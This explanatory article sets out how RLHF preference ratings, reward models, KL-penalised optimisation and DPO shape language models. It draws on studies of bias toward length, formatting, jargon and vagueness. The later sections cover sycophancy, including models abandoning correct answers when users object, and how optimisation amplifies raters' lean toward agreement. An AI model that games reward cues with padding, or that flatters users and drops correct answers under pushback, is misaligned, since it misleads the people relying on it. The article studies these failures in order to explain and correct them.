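# How human preference ratings in RLHF push language models toward agreeable, average outputs

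## How do human ratings become a language model's habits?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to give answers that people rate highly. Raters compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the language model until the second model scores its answers highly. In 2022, OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, which could continue almost any text but often failed to do what the user asked, into an assistant named InstructGPT. RLHF made models far more useful, but it also seemed to give them a similar style. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) lists wordiness, hedging, self-doubt and repeated phrases among ChatGPT's traits, and attributes them to a scoring model that overvalued phrases that didn't help the user.

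Training starts from a base model, a neural network that has learned only to predict the next word or piece of a word in a vast collection of text. It imitates what people write, including their mistakes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. An assistant should know about the misconception, but it shouldn't assert it as fact in half of its answers on the subject.

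The first correction is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects example answers and trains the base model to imitate them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 training prompts for InstructGPT. Good examples are slow to write, though. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a core reason preference data works is that people and AI models find it easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one.

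### What raters see and what they are told

In the next stage, the fine-tuned model answers each prompt several times, and a rater decides which answer is better. A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, with the better one labeled. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, so a ranking of nine produced 36 pairs. They also scored each answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, including whether it expressed an opinion and whether it would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

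Lambert describes other layouts used in other projects: a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", an eight-point scale without ties, and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chat applications. With the eight-point scale, as in other projects, the developers reduced each rating to a win or loss before training on it. A win is only relative, because the rater may be choosing between two wrong answers.

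In its written guidelines, OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters that a helpful answer should use clear language, address the question the user meant to ask even if the user had put it badly, and not ramble or repeat the question. For borderline cases, it told them to consider which answer they would rather get from "a customer assistant who is trying to help you with this task". While raters labelled training data, OpenAI had them put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, so InstructGPT learned from labels that favoured helpfulness. OpenAI had raters put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

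About 40 contractors supplied these judgments. OpenAI hired them through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test, and they were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. They had not written most of the prompts and could not see the setting in which a user would read the answer, so they had to guess what the user wanted. Two of them agreed on a comparison about 73% of the time. OpenAI usually had only one contractor label each comparison, to save money.

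Raters elsewhere have often lacked the time to check what they read. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting from 2023, said that people who graded Google's chatbot Bard sometimes had as little as three minutes per task. Their guidelines included the line "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." The blog post *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces a Guardian account in which a rater for Gemini, Bard's successor, said her time to read, fact-check and rate answers of roughly 500 words had fallen from 30 minutes to 15. Google told the Guardian that such ratings help it measure how well its systems work but do not directly affect its models. If so, the Gemini rater's account is evidence about how Google tests its models more than how it trains them.

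The complaint extends beyond Google. The Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union, surveyed data workers in the United States. More than half of those who receive time estimates for their tasks said the estimates were often too short to do the work accurately. Some 87% said they regularly get tasks they aren't adequately trained for. A hurried rater without the relevant expertise can still see whether an answer is clear, looks complete and sounds confident. Checking whether it is correct takes longer, so many labels probably reflect how the answer comes across rather than whether it is correct.

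### From choices to scores

Training requires rating far more answers than people could read, so the developer trains a reward model to stand in for the raters. The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced so that it takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward.

The link between numbers and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Writing r(A) for the score of answer A:

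P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so equal scores give 50%, and adding ten points to both changes nothing. The developer fits the reward model by minimising the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the preference pairs, which finds the scores that make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

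Suppose raters prefer A to B 60% of the time. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the reward model reproduces them if it scores A higher than B by ln 1.5 = 0.405. Only one person has rated most pairs, so they have no measured percentage. The reward model has to estimate it from its correct and incorrect predictions on similar pairs.

The 60% can arise because every rater chooses A six times in ten, or because six in ten raters consistently prefer A while the other four consistently prefer B. The fitted gap is 0.405 in both cases. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) explain in *RLHF and IIA* that the standard assumption is that everyone shares one base score for each answer, and individuals depart from it only by independent random amounts. This leaves out groups of raters with lasting, opposed preferences, which is one way a minority's preferences can drop out of training.

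Lambert and Calandra write that reward models usually predict people's choices in at most 60 to 75% of held-out comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models matched the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. Two contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so the reward models did almost as well as another human rater would have. The remaining errors matter more than they would in an ordinary classifier, because the next stage of training searches for answers with high scores, whether or not the scores are deserved.

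### From scores to a trained model

The developer then has the language model answer prompts, scores the answers with the reward model, and adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT's developers did this with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Researchers call the model being trained the policy, written π, and treat it as a probability distribution over possible answers.

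Reward alone would be a dangerous target. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that pure reward maximisation makes the distribution collapse, since the best strategy is to give the top-scoring answer every time. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from a reference model, π_ref, usually the SFT model from which it started. The training objective is to maximise

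average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy favours answers that the reference model rarely gives. The coefficient β sets the weight of this penalty, so a smaller β lets the reward count for more. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is there to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and to preserve some variety.

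This objective has an exact solution. For a prompt x and an answer y,

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Korbak and Perez read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

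If A and B, with their gap of 0.405, are the only two possible answers and the reference model gives each half the time, then with β = 1 the factor in favour of A is exp(0.405) = 1.5. The trained model therefore picks A 60% of the time, the same split as the raters'. For other values of β the factor is 1.5 to the power 1/β, so the split widens as β falls below 1 and narrows as β rises above it.

| β | Factor in favour of A | Share of A, if the reference model gives A 50% | Share of A, if the reference model gives A 10% |
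|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 98% | 87% |

The last column shows that the result depends on the reference model as well as the ratings. An answer that raters like but the reference model seldom produces stays rare under weak optimisation and becomes the most common under strong optimisation. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the formula would give B a probability of less than one in a hundred million. This assumes perfect optimisation, and a finite training run may not come near it. Still, when β is below 1, the policy exaggerates the raters' preferences, including any small bias in their choices.

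Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same solution without a separate reward model. They turned the formula round to express the reward through the policy's own probabilities and put the result into the Bradley–Terry loss, where Z(x) cancels. What remains is an ordinary loss on preference pairs:

−log σ( β log[π(winner) / π_ref(winner)] − β log[π(loser) / π_ref(loser)] )

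Minimising the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. The adjustments are largest for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO training as simpler and more stable than reinforcement learning.

Best-of-N sampling doesn't change the language model's weights. The developer draws N answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. If A and B are the only possible answers, are equally likely, and A scores higher by any margin, best-of-4 returns A unless all four draws are B, so it returns A about 94% of the time.

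### Three meanings of "average"

People who complain that chatbots sound average may mean the most probable answer, the answer with the best mean rating, or the compromise that most raters accept. For example, a user might ask for a birthday toast, and ten raters might score three candidates from 1 to 7. The base model usually writes a stock toast, which every rater gives a 3. A risky joke gets a 7 from four raters and a 4 from the other six. A warm, harmless toast gets a 5 from everyone.

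The stock toast is the most probable answer before anyone has rated anything. The joke has the best mean rating, 5.2 against 5.0 for the warm toast. The warm toast is the compromise, since six of the ten raters prefer it to the joke, though only slightly, and all ten prefer it to the stock toast. Rafailov and colleagues mention a related formal concept, the von Neumann winner, which is a policy that wins at least half the time on average against any other policy. Always giving the warm toast would qualify as a von Neumann winner here.

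Which of these the model learns to favour depends partly on how the ratings are combined. Averaging the 1-to-7 scores would train the model toward the joke. Keeping only wins and losses, as most preference training does, favours the warm toast, because four raters' strong preference for the joke then counts no more per rater than six raters' mild preference against it. The stock toast can still come out ahead because π_ref multiplies everything in the formula, so a familiar answer starts with a higher probability, and weak preferences in the ratings may not change that. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that where raters disagree, "aligning to the average labeler preference may not be desirable", for example when a text mostly affects a minority group.

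### Feedback in 2025 and 2026

The formula doesn't require a person to supply the reward, and developers have added many other sources since InstructGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning on ideal answers "written by humans or existing models", followed by reinforcement learning on several reward signals. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's public guidelines for how its models should behave. The weights on the signals shape the result as much as the signals do. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, in an update it withdrew within days. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), an earlier OpenAI post on the same update, describes written principles as the starting point and user clicks as a way to teach models to apply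 them.

A language model can also label the pairs in place of human raters, a role known as an LLM judge. In one common arrangement, people write only a short rubric, and the judge applies it to as many pairs as the developer wants. Developers use LLM judges largely because they are cheaper. Lambert treats a contract of about $500,000 for human preference data as small, and notes that many newcomers skip human data altogether. The leading developers have not made public how they divide the work between people and AI judges.

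For some tasks, a program can check the answer, so human taste hardly matters. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with rules that checked only whether the final answer and the format were correct. The model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The same method works for simple instructions, such as a request that every sentence of a poem begin with the letter g.

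Most writing has no such test, and companies now pay professionals to construct one. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a feature from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a former journalist who joined several hundred people on a project for an undisclosed client. They invented questions that users might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed detailed criteria for what made it ideal. Each task took several hours. The feature links this demand to a worry in the industry that chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever without becoming reliable. With such a checklist, people set the standard instead of judging each answer, and a model can do the grading.

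AI also produces some of the feedback that is supposed to come from people. OpenAI still uses thousands of contractors to improve its models, and *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several of them lost their jobs for having an AI do their work.

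## Why do rated answers grow longer and more heavily formatted?

A hurried rater who judges an answer by the impression it makes will notice how much work seems to have gone into it. A long answer with headings, a numbered list and some technical terms looks complete. Judging this way is somewhat reasonable, since people who know a subject usually have more to say about it and a list can make steps easier to follow. But a language model can easily copy these signs of effort, and training rewards it for doing so.

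A little carelessness among raters can have a large effect. Suppose that length has nothing to do with quality on some set of questions. A rater checks four out of every five pairs properly, and picks the longer answer in half of those. She runs out of time on the fifth and just picks the longer answer. Overall, she picks the longer answer 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100% = 60% of the time. By the earlier calculation, a policy that initially wrote long and short answers equally often would then write the long one 98% of the time at β = 0.1.

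The reward model makes this worse because it is trained to predict raters' choices across thousands of unrelated questions. Length is easier to learn than correctness because it looks the same on every topic, so the model can learn to reward it even if length predicts raters' choices only slightly. The policy can also add a paragraph more easily than it can fix a mistake in its reasoning.

### How much of the reward was length?

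Researchers noticed early that RLHF made answers longer, and mostly dismissed it as a quirk of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the improvement in reward came from the extra length. They trained Llama-7B, a small model, on three public datasets about helpfulness. WebGPT contains long answers to general questions, labeled by human raters. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange and treats the answer with more upvotes as the preferred one. RLCD contains conversations for which a language model wrote both answers, one under instructions to be unhelpful, so it needed no human ratings.

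| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after PPO, in tokens (word pieces) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| How often the longer answer won in the training labels | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and the reward model's score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Win rate against the SFT model after ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
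| Win rate against the SFT model when length was the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

"A Long Way to Go" isolated the effect of length by sorting answers into bins 20 tokens wide and comparing rewards before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bins, so nearly all of the gain came from longer answers. That estimate is shaky because few WebGPT answers after training were as short as those before it. With a heavier KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more, and the share of the gain not due to length was still only 15%. That share was larger on Stack, partly because its answers were already close to the length limit and couldn't grow much.

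Singhal and colleagues then threw the reward model out and trained on a formula:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is a target length, 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of exactly that length earns the full reward of 1, whatever its content. Models trained on this reward beat the SFT model about as often as models trained with a real reward model did. The judges were simulated raters built on OpenAI's models, which may also favor long answers.

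The judges' preference for longer answers can't be the whole explanation, though. When Singhal and colleagues drew eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest, the answers on WebGPT were longer than those from length-only training (141 tokens against 118), yet they won only 48% of comparisons. Removing the KL penalty from length-only training also cut its win rate from 56% to 53% on WebGPT and from 64% to 51% on RLCD. They suspect that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy could lengthen its answers only by making them more descriptive, which would mean that some of the improvement from length-only training was real.

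The bias toward length came mainly from the reward models. In WebGPT's human labels, raters preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. During training, the reward model's confidence stayed low for most pairs. The pairs it became confident about were largely ones where raters had preferred the longer answer, and in its most confident mistakes it scored the longer answer higher when the rater had preferred the shorter one.

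One fix is to discard pairs until longer and shorter answers win equally often. This worked well on Stack, where PPO then produced answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's, and the simulated raters chose them over ordinary PPO's answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT, a reward model trained on the balanced data predicted the raters' choices only 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing, so reward models apparently learn little from those labels apart from length. On RLCD, the correlation with length hardly changed. Tripling β to 0.12 shortened WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 120, but the simulated raters liked them less than ordinary PPO's.

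These results concern small models and reward models from 2023. The same mechanism has since appeared in stronger reward models and in features other than length.

### Lists, bold text, links and emojis

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) counts how often winning and losing answers use formatting. One of its datasets has about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. Another has about 170,000 comparisons from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses GPT-4 as the judge.

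| | People: winning answers | People: losing answers | GPT-4: winning answers | GPT-4: losing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 192 | 160 | 325 | 239 |
| Contain bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| Contain a list | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Contain a link | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Contain an emoji | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

The answers people preferred were longer and had more bold text and lists than the losing answers, and these differences were mostly larger when GPT-4 was the judge. When people judged, winning and losing answers barely differed in their use of links and emojis. This doesn't show that formatting caused the wins, because better models may also format more.

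Zhang and colleagues took answers that contained, say, bold text, and removed the bold without changing the words. They made 200 such pairs for each kind of formatting. A judge unaffected by formatting would choose each version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text in 89.5% of pairs, the version with links in 87%, with emojis in 87% and with lists in 76%. Reward models had different biases. One, FsfairX, chose bold text 95.5% of the time but emojis only 15%, and emojis had been slightly more common among the losing answers in its training data. People did not judge these matched pairs, so the experiment measures only the bias of automated judges.

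A reward model can learn a bias toward formatting from very few examples. Zhang and colleagues took a set of GPT-4's preferences, removed the examples that contained bold text or lists, and trained a reward model on the rest. On the matched pairs, it chose the list 51% of the time and the bold text 57.5% of the time. They then added pairs whose answers differed only in formatting, with the formatted answer preferred. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, a few hundred at most, the reward model chose lists 77.5% of the time and bold text 88% of the time. For lists, even 0.14% raised the rate to 71.5%.

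The set-up made this unusually easy. In the added pairs, only formatting could explain the label, and the experimenters had removed the ordinary examples in which a formatted answer lost. A natural dataset contains formatted answers that win and formatted answers that lose, so a few hundred biased labels would probably affect the scores less. Still, the experiment shows that a consistent preference for formatting can have a large effect on the scores even when it is rare in the data.

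The bias then passes into the language model. Zhang and colleagues used their reward models to train versions of Llama 3, and DPO increased the use of bold text and lists, even with the reward model from the filtered data. PPO and an iterative version of DPO, which repeatedly generates and scores new answers, increased formatting more than a single round of DPO on a fixed set. After one round on 20,000 prompts, iterative DPO produced about as much bias as ordinary DPO did after 60,000. Repeatedly scoring a model's new answers with the same reward model gives it more chances to learn what the reward model overvalues.

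They also tried to remove the bias. Deleting all pairs with bold text or lists eliminated 57% of the data and produced a weaker reward model. A better method gave the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for formatting. They fitted the sum of the two scores to the preference labels and penalised any correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting. The reward model then chose bold text 54.5% of the time, down from 89%, with almost no loss of accuracy on chat comparisons. Because bold text was rare in the data, they had to skip the penalty for batches without any. When they applied it to every batch, accuracy on chat fell from 98% to 84%.

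### What people choose when only one feature changes

If people like lists and long answers, a reward model that scores them highly is working as intended, so its scores need to be compared with people's preferences on the same pairs of answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison for five features: length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, which means touching on many aspects of a subject without saying anything specific about them.

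The researchers built counterfactual pairs, meaning two answers that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature. GPT-4o first rewrote an answer to add the feature. For length, its instructions were to make the answer longer and change nothing else. In another example, it turned a plain sentence about exercise and healthy blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". GPT-4o then rewrote each result to remove the feature. Because both answers in a pair were rewrites, any side effects of rewriting should appear in both.

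Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 queries for each feature. The queries for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. Those for sycophancy were generated questions that contained an opinion, and most of those for vagueness were questions people had written about language processing research. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The judges were paid online workers in the United States and Britain, except for the vagueness pairs, which needed expertise, so the researchers judged those themselves. This makes the vagueness result more vulnerable to the researchers' own expectations than the other results.

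They then gave the same pairs to four open reward models. Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, but the disagreement was very uneven.

The reward models matched people's preferences on structure fairly well. They chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did, and disagreed with people on 12.6% of pairs. Some of that agreement is expected by chance, because two judges who each choose the structured answer about nine times in ten would disagree on only about 19% of pairs even if their choices were unrelated. The reward models did better than that, but not by a lot. People seem to favor structure as much as the reward models do.

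People chose the version with more technical jargon only 20.9% of the time, while the reward models chose it 47.5% of the time. The reward models failed to learn that people mostly dislike jargon, though they didn't favour it overall. They disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs, when unrelated choices at those two rates would have disagreed on about 49%. Their scores therefore gave essentially no information about when people would accept the jargon.

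The reward models did just as badly with vague answers, scoring them higher about 61% of the time and again differing from the human majority on more than half of the pairs. In one pair, the question was how researchers have studied clarifying questions. The specific answer discussed particular kinds of model and how to train them, while the vague one covered broad headings such as "Diverse Applications" and "Ongoing Challenges". Most people preferred the specific answer, but the reward model scored the vague one higher. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague claims may go unpenalized in training data because they are harder to prove false. A rater without time to check facts would be especially likely to accept them.

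Length fell in between. People chose the longer version 33.7% of the time, against 60.1% for the reward models.

To find the source of the gap, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the reward models' training data. When only one answer had list-style structure, it won 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time, so the reward models were trained on data that slightly favored jargon. In ordinary answers, jargon often accompanies real expertise, and raters may choose those answers for the expertise. When the experiment separated jargon from expertise, most people preferred the answer without jargon. The researchers add that raters may notice a feature more when it is isolated than in an ordinary answer, which could make the experiment overstate people's usual dislike of jargon.

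On average, people slightly disfavoured answers with more of these features, while a reward model clearly favoured them. Across the counterfactual pairs, the average correlation between the amount of a feature and the choice of answer was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model. People did like structured answers, although the average hides this.

Using LLMs as judges would not have solved the problem. The preferences of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro also differed from people's, most of all on length and vagueness, and these models chose flattering answers more often than people did. All three are old now, but they came from leading developers. A developer who used such judges to label preference pairs would have added these biases to the data even if no human rater shared them.

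### Teaching the reward model to ignore the cue

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested counterfactual data augmentation as a remedy. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer, without changing which answer was marked as the winner. This gives the reward model many examples in which the longer, vaguer or more technical answer loses. Between 500 and 1,000 new pairs per feature were enough for a measurable change.

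The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often the models and people chose the altered answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Disagreement dropped by about 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Chance could explain the changes for length, structure and sycophancy. The reward models had not been choosing structured or flattering answers more often than people did, so teaching them to avoid those features made them choose such answers less often than people did.

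One reward model can learn several corrections at once. After training on length, jargon and vagueness together, the model chose answers with jargon about 23% of the time, down from 47.5% and close to the human rate of 20.9%. It chose longer answers 45.2% of the time, down from 60.1% but still well above the human rate of 33.7%. Its accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, fell by less than one point.

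The method works where the developer already knows that people dislike a feature, but it can do harm where people like the feature. Someone therefore has to compare the reward model's scores with people's preferences, feature by feature, before deciding what to correct. Bharadwaj and colleagues also did not train a language model on the corrected scores, so they could not tell how much shorter or more specific its answers would become.

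### Aren't longer answers often better?

There is a good case that longer and more heavily formatted answers are better. A person who asks how to appeal a parking fine may need the deadline, the address and the grounds for appeal, and including all three makes the answer longer. Writing out the reasoning for a maths problem also adds length, and can make the answer more accurate. Singhal and colleagues accept that optimising for length can be legitimate, because longer answers may contain more information. The case is stronger for lists, since people chose them about as often as reward models did when the answers differed in little else.

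The main evidence against a human preference for longer answers is that people rejected the longer version in about two-thirds of the counterfactual pairs. But GPT-4o had been instructed to lengthen those answers without changing anything else, so most of what it added was padding. The result is weak evidence of how people judge long answers full of useful detail.

These findings fit together if people like the extra content that usually comes with length and dislike length without it. Before optimisation, a reward model can do reasonably well by scoring length, because the longer of two ordinary answers often contains more content. Once the policy is trained against the reward model, it can add length without adding content, so length becomes a less reliable guide. As a small example, after the labels in the Stack experiment were balanced for length, the policy wrote shorter answers than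 before, and the simulated raters preferred them.

### How much preference survives an adjustment for style

Chatbot rankings offer a way to estimate the effect of style on ordinary users' choices. Chatbot Arena ranked models by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to visitors' votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group behind the site, introduced an adjustment called style control, which adds differences in style to the same equation:

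P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

θ is the strength of each model. The z terms measure how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists, and the γ coefficients measure how much each difference matters to voters. The length difference is measured as a fraction of the answers' combined length, so 500 against 520 tokens is a small difference and 20 against 40 is a large one.

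LMSYS put the differences on a common scale, so the coefficients are comparable. The coefficient for length was 0.249, while those for lists, headings and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. For two equally strong models, an advantage of one standard deviation in length raised the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. The same advantage in lists raised it to just under 51%. When LMSYS did not control for length, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, to 0.111. Much of the apparent appeal of lists was therefore due to answers with lists tending to be longer.

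After the adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. A version of GPT-4o stayed first. AlpacaEval, which uses an automated judge, has a similar length-controlled version whose formula limits the effect of very large length differences.

Style alone helps predict which answer people will vote for, but most of the uncertainty remains. In a blog analysis of 98,000 Arena comparisons, ascl1u tried to predict the winner from eleven features, including length, formatting and reading level, without using the meaning of the text. The predictions scored 0.656 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

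A later comparison, Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), draws on choices people made between two answers while using a chat application. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. After adjustment for length, formatting and loading time, two models that tended to write long answers dropped in the ranking, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 8th. GPT-5 Chat rose from 2nd to 1st. None of the 13 models moved more than three places, so the order stayed mostly the same.

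Users in this study also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests they may have taken the wait as a sign of careful thought. If so, this is an unusually clear example of people rewarding apparent effort, because a delay contains no information for the user. Slower models might also have been better in ways the adjustment missed.

The same uncertainty applies to every coefficient because the data are observational. If a good explanation makes an answer both longer and more convincing, the regression will attribute some of the answer's quality to its length. Style control can then lower a model's rating because its answers are thorough. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and proposed randomised trials to resolve it.

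The Chatbot Arena site, now named Arena, still uses the method and has tested a version that also adjusts for emojis and for how positive or negative an answer sounds. It publishes its rankings for text, images, search and documents both with and without style control. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat, so in August 2025 Arena made the unadjusted ranking the default for search. In May 2026 it began correcting for two more biases in votes collected during ongoing chats, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.

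Small biases can greatly affect the order near the top of such a ranking. On 22 November 2026, after more than 9.2 million votes on 427 models, the Arena (2026) text ranking had Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points and Muse Spark 1.2 fifteenth with 1,493. On the usual scale for these scores, a model with a 34-point lead wins about 55% of the time. In 2024, one standard deviation of extra length added about 43 points to a model's score. If length still has that much influence, it could outweigh the gap between first and fifteenth place in a ranking without style control.

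## Why does training on ratings make models agree with their users?

Unlike the use of lists, agreement depends on what the user has said. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it affirms a user's stated or implied view even though accuracy or good judgment calls for a different answer. Such a model would have given a better answer if the user hadn't revealed their opinion. A model isn't sycophantic when it confirms a correct sum or repeats a common misconception that the user didn't suggest.

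Ratings might encourage models to agree with users even when the users are mistaken. A rater who shares the user's mistake will mark down a correction as an error, and other raters may still find the correction unfriendly.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) tested five leading assistants of 2023 on four kinds of writing task and found sycophancy in all of them. In one test, the prompt for a factual question includes a wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". In another, the user responds to the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Yao, Parihar and colleagues note in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) that, across several studies, objections like this have led chat models to drop a correct answer on 10 to 80% of questions, depending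 on the model and the wording.

Sharma and colleagues then asked whether the ratings were responsible. In existing preference data, raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, even after the researchers accounted for truthfulness and other qualities. People and reward models also chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one in a "non-negligible fraction" of cases. Optimising answers against a reward model sometimes made them less truthful and more sycophantic.

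They concluded that human preferences were probably part of the cause. Their results did not explain how a modest preference among raters becomes a strong tendency in a model, or why optimisation made sycophancy worse in some cases but not in others.

### When optimisation increases agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) answer both questions with a calculation. They consider prompts where the user states or implies something false, and sort the possible answers into those that endorse the claim (A = 1) and those that correct it (A = 0).

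As the first section explained, ideal training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and divides by Z. Here Z is simply the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers. The share of agreeing answers after training is therefore the average of A × exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers, divided by Z. Subtracting the share before training leaves

change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z

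The covariance is positive if agreeing answers tend to have larger multipliers than correcting ones. Because A is always 0 or 1, the formula simplifies to

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share of the reference model's answers that agree, m₁ is the average multiplier among agreeing answers and m₀ is the average among correcting ones. Agreement rises if m₁ is larger than m₀ and falls if it is smaller.

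Suppose the reference model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and raters favour agreeing answers over correcting ones by 55 to 45. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this preference corresponds to a score gap of ln(55/45) = 0.20. For simplicity, assume that all agreeing answers have the same score and all correcting answers score zero. With β = 0.1, m₀ is 1, m₁ is exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4, and Z is 0.2 × 7.4 + 0.8 × 1, or about 2.3. The change is then 0.2 × 0.8 × 6.4 / 2.3, or about 45 percentage points, so the raters' 55–45 preference raises agreement from 20% to about 65%.

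The same calculation gives these results for other starting points and other raters, still at β = 0.1:

| Raters' preference, agreeing against correcting | Agreement if it starts at 1% | Agreement if it starts at 20% | Agreement if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 to 55 | 0.1% | 3% | 12% |
| 50 to 50 | 1% | 20% | 50% |
| 55 to 45 | 7% | 65% | 88% |

When raters are evenly split, agreement doesn't change, however strong the optimisation. When they lean slightly towards corrections, the same training nearly eliminates sycophancy.

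The effect also depends on the reference model. Shapira and colleagues point out that if this model is confident of the truth whatever the user believes, p(1 − p) is close to zero and training has almost nothing to amplify. This protection is weaker when β is very small. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, perfect optimisation would turn 1% agreement into more than 99%.

### Average scores and extreme scores

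When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the change in agreement is approximately

p(1 − p) × (average score of agreeing answers − average score of correcting answers) / β

Shapira and colleagues call the difference in brackets the mean reward gap. In the example, with β = 1, the approximation gives a rise from 20% to 23.2%, close to the exact answer of 23.4%. With β = 0.1, it gives 52%, but the exact answer is 65%, so the approximation works only when optimisation is weak (large β).

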